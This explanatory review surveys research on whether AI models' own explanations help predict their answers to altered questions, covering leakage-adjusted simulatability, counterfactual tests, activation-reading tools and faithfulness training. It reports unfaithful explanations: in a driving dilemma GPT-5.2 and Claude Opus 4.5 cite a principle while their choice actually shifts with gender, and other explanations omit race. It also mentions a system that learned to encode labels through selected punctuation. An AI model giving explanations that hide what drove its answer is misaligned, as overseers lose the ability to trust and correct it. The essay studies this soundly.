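Researchers can't withhold explanations at test time if they want to know whether a rationalisation helps predict the answer it explains. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) show the explanation and then try to correct for what it reveals about the answer.

Their predictor is T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, which they train on the target model's outputs. During training they randomly remove either the input or the explanation from some examples, so the same predictor can guess the output from both or from either one alone.

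For each test item i, let aᵢ be 1 if the guess from both is correct and bᵢ be 1 if the guess from the input alone is correct; otherwise they are 0. The explanation counts as leaking (kᵢ = 1) if the predictor can get the output from the explanation alone, and as non-leaking (kᵢ = 0) if it can't. The leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is the average gain in each group, averaged over the two groups:

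$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}(a_i - b_i), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1).$$

Here n_k is the number of items in group k. Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those 90 items, the predictor gets 72 outputs right from the input alone and all 90 with the explanation, a gain of 20 percentage points. On the other 10, it gets 8 right from the input alone and 6 with the explanation, a loss of 20 points. Its overall accuracy rises from 80 to 96 per cent, but the LAS is zero.

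The LAS only partly adjusts for leakage. If the explanations in this example had made no difference to the 10 non-leaking items, the LAS would still be 10 points, even if every leaking explanation just stated the answer. A few non-leaking items can also dominate the score, since each of the 10 counts nine times as much as a leaking one. Pruthi and colleagues make a similar objection and add that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks.

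This matters because leakage is common. By the predictor's estimate, about 85 per cent of the explanations people wrote for a set of commonsense questions leaked the answer, as did about 97 per cent of those for a task where people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Hase and colleagues don't regard this as a fault, since a good reason often makes the answer obvious.

The study's target models were also versions of T5 and had learned to write explanations from human examples. The table gives their LAS in percentage points with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

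| Who wrote the explanation, and how | Sentence pairs | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| People, for their own answers | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 |
| A model that answers and then gives a reason | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 |
| A model that writes a reason for every possible answer and then chooses | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 |
| A model that writes its reasoning and then answers | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 |
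| A model that answers and explains separately | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 |

The model that answers and then gives a reason produces rationalisations in the strict sense. The predictor used these to guess 99.97 per cent of the model's outputs correctly on sentence pairs, the highest accuracy, but their leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) was no better than that of human explanations. The rationalisations had no detectable benefit on commonsense questions. The model that wrote a reason for every possible answer gave the best results, but its reasons were part of the input when it chose, so they could influence the choice.

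LAS scores also varied with details unrelated to the explanations. When the models were retrained with different random starting values, the rationalisation score on commonsense questions was −1.31, 0.32 and 6.33. Replacing T5 with RoBERTa-Large as the predictor lowered the score for human explanations of sentence pairs from 4.31 to −1.09. Small differences in LAS are therefore weak evidence that one method's explanations are better than another's.

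Some later work dropped the precaution. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, showed their students highlights at test time, arguing that highlights contain nothing that isn't already in the input. They found that highlighting pairs of related phrases helped most. But the trivial highlights show that the choice of which words to highlight can itself encode the answer, so some of this benefit could be leakage.

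### Explanations optimised to teach

If a student's accuracy measures the quality of an explanation, researchers can also use it to improve the explanation. Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, do this with attention. A transformer computes attention many times in parallel, in units called heads, and it isn't obvious which heads make a good explanation. Their method learns a weight for each one:

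$$e = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_h \lambda_h s^h\Big),$$

where s^h contains the average score that head h gives each token before the softmax. The weights λ_h are never negative and add up to 1, and most of them end up at zero.

Training alternates between updating the student and updating the explanation, while the target model stays fixed. The student takes a step towards matching both the target model's outputs and the current explanations. The procedure then measures how well the student predicts the target model on other inputs, without explanations, and adjusts the λ_h in the direction that would have made the student's step improve those predictions more.

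The table shows the median simulation accuracy of five students on film reviews, in per cent.

| Explanations during training | 500 reviews | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| Attention, average of all heads | 83.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 |
| Attention, optimised weights | 91.5 | 92.6 | 92.8 |

The optimised explanations added nearly 10 points with 500 reviews, far more than any fixed method. On pictures from 100 classes, they added 0.8 to 1.9 points. Integrated Gradients helped a little with 500 reviews, but it lowered accuracy with more reviews and in every comparison on the pictures. Its second place in the earlier study therefore seems to depend on the student and the training method, whereas attention did well in both studies.

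The optimised gains probably overstate how much the finished explanations would help another learner. The student learned alongside the explanations, always using them through its own attention, so they may suit that student in particular. Withholding explanations at test time at least removes the easiest way for them to reveal the label. Fernandes and colleagues mention an earlier system that showed students the explanations during the test and sometimes learned to signal the label by selecting only punctuation marks or stopwords.

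Hase and colleagues had tried something similar with written explanations. They rewarded the target model when its explanation helped the predictor and penalised it when the explanation alone revealed the answer. With the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four LAS scores improved significantly, and it remained negative.

### From machine students to human readers

If explanations help a student model more than random highlights do, they contain something a network can learn from. This is poor evidence that a person could learn it too. Pruthi and colleagues also ran a small test with people, in which attention highlights brought no detectable benefit over random ones.

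Hase and colleagues compared people with a trained predictor, T5. Three of the researchers did T5's task on 600 items, without training on the target model's outputs. The explanation had corrected T5's wrong guess on 159 of these items. It corrected the person's guess on only 50 of those 159, made no difference to the person's accuracy on 104, and misled the person on 5. The explanation had misled T5 on another 85 items, but it misled the person on only 23 of them. The item scores for T5 and for people had a rank correlation of 0.29, so T5 was a better guide than chance but would often have been wrong about whether a particular explanation helps a person.

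Those people were experts reading sentences. Highlighted words probably widen the gap between student models and people, because a student model can combine weak hints from thousands of reviews in a way a person can't. A company that wants to train a cheap copy of its hiring model could use attention highlights to reduce the number of training examples it needs, but it shouldn't expect its recruiters to benefit from reading them.

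Fernandes and colleagues asked three volunteers which of four heat maps came closest to how they would explain a similar decision themselves. The volunteers clearly favoured the optimised maps, which might be easier for people to use because they look more natural. But the volunteers never had to predict the target model's answers, so it remains unknown whether the maps that helped the student models most would also help a person predict those answers.

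## Whether a model's own account predicts its answers to altered questions

A language model can also explain its answers in sentences that anyone can read, whereas heat maps and word lists take some interpreting. Researchers usually evaluate these explanations with the altered-input test.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* opens with a sensible explanation that fails to predict GPT-4's answer to a related question. GPT-4 answered Yes to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" and explained that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people rarely eat pork. When asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, it answered No, though its explanation would lead a reader to expect Yes.

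### Precision and generality

The 2023 study scores explanations on two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C}\mathbf{1}\{h(x') = M(x')\}, \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C|(|C|-1)}\sum_{x' \neq x''} s(x', x'').$$

C is the set of altered questions whose answers a reader can infer from the explanation, h(x′) is the answer the reader infers, M(x′) is the model's actual answer, and s measures how similar two questions are. Precision is thus the share of inferred answers that match the model's, and generality is higher when the questions in C are less similar to each other. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because a reader can use it to answer a wider range of questions, although it is false.

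GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the altered questions after reading the explanation. In one example from their instructions, the explanation is that a bee hummingbird weighs 2 grams and so could not balance a scale with a 1-gram pea on it. The altered question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it, and the expected answer is Yes, because a bill also weighs about a gram. But the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues object that the predictor would need to know what the model believes a bill weighs, so the item mainly tests general knowledge.

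The researchers used two kinds of task. In one, the model answered yes/no questions from StrategyQA that take several steps of factual reasoning, and people inferred its answers to altered questions. In the other, the model chose the more helpful of two replies to an online post, and GPT-4, rather than people, inferred its choices.

| Explanation | Precision on StrategyQA (%) | Precision on choosing replies (%) |
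|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reasoning before the answer | 77.3 | 86.3 |
| GPT-3.5, reasons after the answer | 76.8 | 85.2 |
| GPT-4, reasoning before the answer | 81.1 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4, reasons after the answer | 83.9 | 91.5 |

Precision had almost no correlation with generality or with people's ratings of how correct and coherent an explanation was. The correlation with these ratings was about 0.02, while different raters' scores correlated at about 0.38. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to help them predict its answers.

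To check that bad explanations would lower precision, the researchers made the model argue for the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. But these explanations also misinformed readers about the model's original answer, and that alone might have misled them just as badly. A no-explanation control would have shown how much the reasons mattered, and Mayne and colleagues criticise the study for lacking one.

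In January 2026, Hong and Roth published an experiment that gives a rough idea of what a control would have found. They also used StrategyQA, with GPT-4 as one of the target models, and let the predictor decline to guess. On altered questions written by language models, GPT-4.1 without explanations correctly predicted 82.6 to 86.0 per cent of the answers it attempted, compared with 86.5 to 88.6 per cent when it had them. A precision of 81 to 84 per cent is therefore no evidence that GPT-4's explanations helped. The comparison is approximate, because GPT-4.1 attempted fewer questions without explanations, and these were probably easier.

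*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to news summaries and medical suggestions. Longer outputs like these are harder to score, since two good summaries of an article may have few words in common. Explanations helped people predict the summaries, but left much room for improvement on the medical suggestions. The paper suggests that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. Knowledge is difficult to test this way because no explanation of one answer can list everything else the model believes.

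### Real records with one or two changes

Mayne and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that models' own explanations help predict their behaviour. Earlier tests of faithfulness often added a misleading hint to a question, such as that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and checked whether the model's explanation cited the hint as a reason for its answer. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues point out that recent models rarely follow such hints, so these tests have little left to detect.

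The paper's own test uses 7,000 pairs of an original and an altered input, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the target model reads a description of a person and makes a yes/no prediction, for example whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. The altered input is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, because changing one feature artificially can produce impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. The seventh dataset consists of generated dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups, and the altered version changes the make-up of the groups.

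Eighteen target models answered questions and explained their answers. Sometimes the explanation came before the answer, so not all of the explanations are rationalisations in the strict sense. Five language models, four of which were also target models, acted as predictors, and the results are averages over these five.

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.50 to 82.05 per cent. The normalised gain, which divides this rise by the room for improvement, is

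$$\frac{0.8205 - 0.7250}{1 - 0.7250} = \frac{0.0955}{0.2750} \approx 0.347,$$

so the explanations removed about a third of the errors. The table shows this and five other target models. Its last column gives the share of explanations with which all five predictors were wrong.

| Target model | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) | All five wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
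| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 3.8 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 8.1 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

All 18 models had statistically significant gains, from 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11.0 to 36.5 per cent after normalisation. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave better explanations of their own answers, but the proprietary models showed no such trend. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

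The normalised gain varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8 per cent on diabetes but only 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where the four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative gains. The figure for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4 per cent, which means that predictions of its moral choices were less accurate with its explanations than without them.

Without explanations, the predictors too often expected small changes to a question to change the target model's answer. Correcting this accounted for part of the overall gain. When the answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12 and 20 per cent, perhaps by conveying what information the model used, or simply by making its first answer seem less likely to change. A predictor that always repeats the original answer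 would be a useful extra control.

Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the predictor sees only the altered question, without the original question or its answer. The gains were still positive for all the Qwen 3 models, but this is a weaker control than the original one, which includes the answer, because predictors given an explanation see the answer too. The gain was largest for Qwen 3 0.6B, which had the least helpful explanations by the usual measure. That model gives nearly the same answer to everything, so a predictor learns a lot from seeing a single answer.

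Stronger predictors benefited less from the explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5 points, while the three open models gained 11 to 12. The two stronger predictors also gained a smaller share of the possible improvement, about 24 per cent compared with 33 to 36 per cent for the others. The figures for the stronger two come from far fewer predictions, but they suggest that an even more capable predictor might gain even less.

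### Explanations written by another model

Any sensible discussion of an employee's prospects might help a predictor, even if it is unrelated to how the target model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

The target models' own explanations produced normalised gains of 30.2 to 35.9 per cent, averaged by family, compared with 28.0 to 33.2 per cent for the replacements. The models' own explanations had an advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which was statistically significant for all five families. The replacements therefore produced 88 to 95 per cent of the gain from the models' own explanations. If accuracy without explanations is about 72 per cent, the advantage amounts to roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy.

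One case shows where that advantage can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's included low pay, an entry-level position, age and education. In the altered record, the employee had more education and had been there longer, and the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they had the target model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

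Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that an outside observer can't get from the model's inputs and outputs. Some of the advantage could come from reasoning the model wrote before answering, but the Gemma models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

Self-knowledge limited to a model's general habits would also explain the result. A model that generally treats short tenure as a warning sign will predict resignations from it and mention it when asked for reasons, without examining how it reached this particular answer. Mayne and colleagues similarly suggest in their summary that models may have learned about their own behaviour during training. The distinction matters little for ordinary predictions, but when a model departs from its habits, an explanation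 based on them would be wrong.

### When the explanation misleads everyone

For about 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, all five predictors were wrong. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, but their definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases were presumably hard to predict anyway, so the figure overstates how often explanations caused the error.

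Their clearest example is one of the driving dilemmas. If the car continued straight, four men would die, and if it swerved, four women would. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Someone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that the car would continue straight after the swap too, and neither explanation mentioned gender.

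Such omissions did not show a general pattern of hiding bias. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when the altered record changed a person's education, but not when it changed race, sex or age. In the breast cancer data, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 once explained an income prediction without mentioning race or marital status, then changed the prediction when these were altered.

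Randomness in the target models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues asked two of the models the same questions many times and calculated how well a predictor would do if it always knew the most common answer. Its normalised gain would be 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, more than twice the gain from each model's explanations.

A model's stated confidence helps readers somewhat to decide which explanations to trust. When target models' stated confidence was high, explanations added 11.9 points of accuracy, compared with 4.5 points when it was low. The highly confident answers were not more likely to be correct. The pattern was consistent for the proprietary models but not for the smaller open ones.

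### People gained confidence but little accuracy

The predictors in that study were all language models, but Hong and Roth's January study also tested people. It compared seven ways of altering a StrategyQA question. In three of them, language models wrote the altered question. The other four made specific changes, such as replacing a word (a cheetah outrunning a "sports car" instead of a "car"), changing a quantity ("some birds" instead of "all birds"), adding background facts, or reversing an assumption behind the question.

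Explanations raised the average accuracy of the language-model predictors by about 30 points for the weaker one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1, but these gains are misleadingly large. Hong and Roth counted every refusal to guess as an error, and explanations made the predictors more willing to guess. The share of questions attempted rose by about 32 and 15 points respectively, almost exactly as much as accuracy did.

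In one test, GPT-4.1 predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions that GPT-4 had written, with and without the explanations GPT-4 gave after answering the original questions. GPT-4.1 attempted 74.5 per cent of the altered questions without explanations and 91.0 per cent with them, and its overall accuracy rose from 62.2 to 80.7 per cent. If it had tossed a coin on every question it declined, its accuracy would have been 75.0 per cent without explanations and 85.2 per cent with them, a gain of about 10 points instead of 18.5. The same adjustment roughly halves the average gains, to about 15 points for the weaker predictor and 7 or 8 for the stronger. These averages are approximate because a few rows of the published tables give an accuracy higher than the share of questions attempted, which is impossible.

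Gains of this size are still worth having, and Hong and Roth found one plausible source of them. When GPT-4 had got the original question wrong, its explanations made predictors less likely to expect the same answer again, by 20 to 30 percentage points on the questions written by language models. A mistaken explanation can show a reader what the mistake was, and therefore which altered questions it would not affect. The effect was less consistent for the other two target models, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.3-70B.

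The 28 human participants had to guess every time, so refusals can't have distorted their results. They first predicted GPT-4's answers without explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

People made 700 predictions in each round and got 14 more right in the round with explanations. If the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, so the improvement could easily be chance. Everyone also did the round with explanations second, so practice may have contributed. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently help both people and language models, but this evidence is too weak to support that conclusion for people.

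The rise in confidence is more worrying than the small size of the accuracy gain. Participants' comments show how that rise can happen. One participant predicted an answer correctly, then read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous and switched to a wrong prediction. Others noticed that the altered question changed a condition the explanation didn't cover, so they had to guess.

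GPT-4.1's results can't replace human results here, because the language-model predictors agreed with the participants on only about 60 per cent of items, which is low for yes/no questions.

### Reasons, reasoning and quoted sentences

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared models' own explanations with feature attributions in the same test. They used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that can't be answered from the passage. The second question in each pair is a different question about the same passage, not a small variation on the first. GPT-5-mini had to predict either the target model's exact answer or that the target model would call the question unanswerable.

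The table gives the gain in exact matches, in percentage points. The last row is the average for reasoning written by the other two target models.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Important sentence and word, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
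| Reasons after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Other models' step-by-step reasoning | +20.9 | +16.9 | +21.0 |

The rationalisations helped only a little. For Llama, they changed 90 of GPT-5-mini's 1,204 predictions from wrong to right and 51 from right to wrong. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain for Llama fell to 1.6 points.

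Step-by-step reasoning did far better, but it comes before the answer, so it is not a post-hoc explanation. Other models' reasoning about the same passage provided 87 to 94 per cent of the gain, so most of the benefit was not specific to the model being predicted. The replaced explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study gave a similar result.

Reasoning probably had such an advantage because the predictor could not see the passage. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5-mini first guessed 1890. After seeing in the target model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. A reader with the passage could have noticed this without the reasoning.

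Reasoning had no such advantage in the other studies, where nothing comparable was hidden. The 2023 precision scores were similar for reasoning and rationalisations, as were the gains in Hong and Roth's January experiment. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen 3 models gave to users were more helpful than their private reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning was more than five times as long.

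Hiding the passage is also a problem for the attributions, even though the highest-scoring sentence did better than a random one for Llama. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence, nearly all the benefit disappeared. The original sentences contain names, dates and other details that the rewriting could leave out, and answers in SQuAD are usually phrases copied from the passage.

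### Asking the model what would change its answer

Explanations could also state directly when the answer would be different. A company could ask its hiring model for the smallest change to Jason's application that would turn the Yes into a No. The model's reply would be a counterfactual explanation, and anyone could check it by running the model on the changed application.

Models have done poorly at predicting their own answers to altered questions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually edit an input so that their answer changed, but that they altered far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, they typically made changes too small to affect the answer. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) also found that models sometimes struggled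 to write counterfactual explanations, and that their answers to the changed input often contradicted those explanations.

For Jason, the first kind of failure would be to remove his degree, his experience and his good interview all at once. The answer would probably become No, but the company would not learn which of these mattered. The second would be to cut his experience from two years to twenty months and wrongly say that this would get him rejected.

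These results are compatible with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found in 2026. A model's explanation may correctly state that experience counted in Jason's favour even if the model cannot accurately report how much experience it requires. That explanation would help a predictor if the next applicant had no experience, but not if they had eighteen months.

### Why explanations did better here than in ALMANACS

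Mayne and colleagues (2026) used test items much closer to the explained ones than ALMANACS did. When they allowed up to three and then five features to differ, the normalised gain for Qwen 3 32B fell each time. An explanation of one answer seems most useful for inputs that closely resemble the original.

The target models were also newer. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Gemma 3 4B is about as large as the ALMANACS models and had the highest gain of all 18. Better training may matter more. In Olmo 3, a family of models with published versions from each stage of training, explanations generally became more helpful during the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

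The predictor also had a simpler task. It received one explanation alongside an altered version of the same case and could check whether the explanation had mentioned the changed features, instead of having to combine ten explanations.

The no-explanation controls also differed, which favours the newer study. Its predictors received only one of the target model's answers, while GPT-4 received ten, so explanations had less to add.

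## Predicting behaviour found in real conversations

Mayne and colleagues' records had a fixed list of features that could have influenced an answer, but prompts from real users have no such list. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a procedure for finding odd answers to real prompts and then editing the prompts to find the cause. They used it to test three tools that read a model's internal activations, and the model's own explanations. Neither the tools nor the explanations improved predictions, except that explanations from specially trained models helped weak predictors.

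### From an odd answer to a true or false claim

One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's randomNum(max, min) function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9.

CHIVE samples 30 answers to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. Gemma made the randomNum error in 26 of its 30 answers. An agent, also running on Opus 4.6, then tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt and samples 30 new answers after each. When the agent showed Gemma the function without the rest of the script, the error rate was about 93 per cent. Renaming the parameters from "max" and "min" to "upper" and "lower" reduced it to about 57 per cent. With "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30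 answers, so the original names had evidently caused it.

Each edit can become a test item, a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues discard items with changes in between, so that chance variation is less likely to make a label wrong. If a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two rates measured on 30 answers each has a standard error of about 13 points.

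Each investigation yields up to two true and two false claims. The false ones are plausible because they come from edits that the agent thought worth trying, such as removing the rest of the script. Karvonen and colleagues removed a claim if its cause was vague, if the edit changed several things at once, or if a second agent could not reproduce the effect. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model.

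### Three tools that read activations

In the no-explanation control, the predictor reads the conversation and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the other conditions it can also query one tool up to five times. All three tools work on activations, the numbers that a model computes in its layers while processing a text:

- An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt.
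- A natural-language autoencoder is a pair of models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large set, each with a short verbal label.

The main score is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for the claims about Gemma:

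| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only (control) | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The tools did not help Opus 4.8 with Qwen3-8B either. Varying the number of queries and the amount of output per query changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this did not help.

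The results for accuracy were similar. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones. Weighted by the numbers of true and false claims, its overall accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points.

The tools changed the predictor's verdict on roughly a tenth of the claims. For the animation script, the autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed towards the misleading names. But in another conversation, Gemma had to name a channel on the streaming site Twitch and chose "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied it from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would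 make no difference. Without the autoencoder, it had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

A reader replying to the forum version of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* asked whether the tools more often suggested wrong causes or missed the right ones. The published figures aren't enough to tell. When the autoencoder changed the predictor's verdict on a true claim, the change was towards "no effect" 82 per cent of the time. This can happen because a description is misleading, as with the Twitch channel, or because it leaves out the cause.

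The autoencoder's output rarely described the cause. Karvonen and colleagues used Opus 4.8 as a judge to search it for statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour, and found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 per cent). Searching every token in the conversation, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2 per cent. Weaker clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, so they carried some information. But combining them with the control's predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001, which suggests that the predictor could already get the same information from the conversation.

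### Why the tools had looked better before

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had worked in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and an investigator tries to find it. On one such benchmark, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, agents with natural-language autoencoders did better than agents without them. Narrow training of this kind tends to leave unusual content in the activations. If a model is trained to hide a secret word, the word may show up in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. The words "max" and "min" were already visible, so a tool that reported them gave the predictor little new information.

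Training an autoencoder doesn't encourage it to name causes either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the training score depends on how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation. A description can score well by listing what the activation represents, without mentioning what the model will do because of it.

The descriptions can still contain information that is hard to get from the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Qwen3-8B had to guess hidden attributes of texts, such as the native language of an English essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, it did better with descriptions of four to eight activations than with the text. However, Qwen3-8B is a far weaker reader than Opus 4.8, which might have noticed the same things in the essay. And a predictor who knows that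 a model has recognised a writer's native language still doesn't know whether the model's answer depends on it.

### The target model's own explanations

Karvonen and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to explain their own odd behaviour. Five predictors, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8, judged the claims with and without these explanations. The explanations did not improve the predictions.

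The researchers then trained both models to write explanations like CHIVE's reports, which list the causes of a behaviour and the edits that support them. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but harmed the strongest. These explanations were specific and confidently worded but often wrong, so a strong predictor that relied on them could replace a better guess with a worse one.

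In a separate test with planted hints, the explanations were often wrong. The smaller model judged moral dilemmas after the user had given an opinion, then explained its verdict. After training, it attributed the verdict to the user's opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed it, but also in 82 per cent of the cases where it had not. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, with 61 and 31 per cent.

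The untrained models' explanations didn't help, whereas Mayne and colleagues found gains for all 18 of their target models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the kind of task may explain the difference, which seems more likely than the obvious alternatives. Weak target models can't be the reason, because even the smallest Qwen 3 model gave helpful explanations of its answers about tabular records. The strength of the predictors can't be the whole reason, because the untrained models' explanations didn't help the weak predictors either.

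An employee's record has about ten fields, so an explanation that names three or four of them has a fair chance of including whatever changes. But an answer to a long prompt can depend on almost anything. In one case, Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two television programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers and cited the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen3-8B picked it in 4 of 30 answers.

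The tasks also differ in how the researchers chose the answers. CHIVE selects behaviour that surprised a capable reader, much of it mistaken, whereas Mayne and colleagues did not select for surprising answers. Gemma's explanation could hardly be expected to mention the misleading parameter names, because a model that could identify them as misleading would probably not have made the error. There seems to be no comparable test on ordinary answers to long prompts, so the effect of open-ended prompts can't be separated from the effect of choosing odd behaviour.

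### Training on planted hints

Training can make a model's reasoning much more informative about one kind of influence without helping much elsewhere. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added hints to questions, like the Stanford professor's opinion in earlier faithfulness tests. They rewarded the target model when a predictor could tell from its reasoning what the model would have answered without the hint.

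This training raised the predictor's score by 35 points on questions with planted hints, but by only 2 points on general questions. The two gains are not on quite the same scale, because the score for hints is the geometric mean of the predictor's accuracy on influential and on harmless hints, while the score for general questions is ordinary accuracy. On one dataset, the predictor detected 87 per cent of influential hints after training, up from 12 per cent, while false alarms stayed below 3 per cent.

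Hase and Potts also ran a control without the reasoning, which makes the 2-point gain look even less impressive. On two of the four datasets with general questions, the improvement came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict even without the reasoning. On the other two, the benefit of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 and from 1.5 to 3.0 points. Training on one kind of question also did not carry over to the other.

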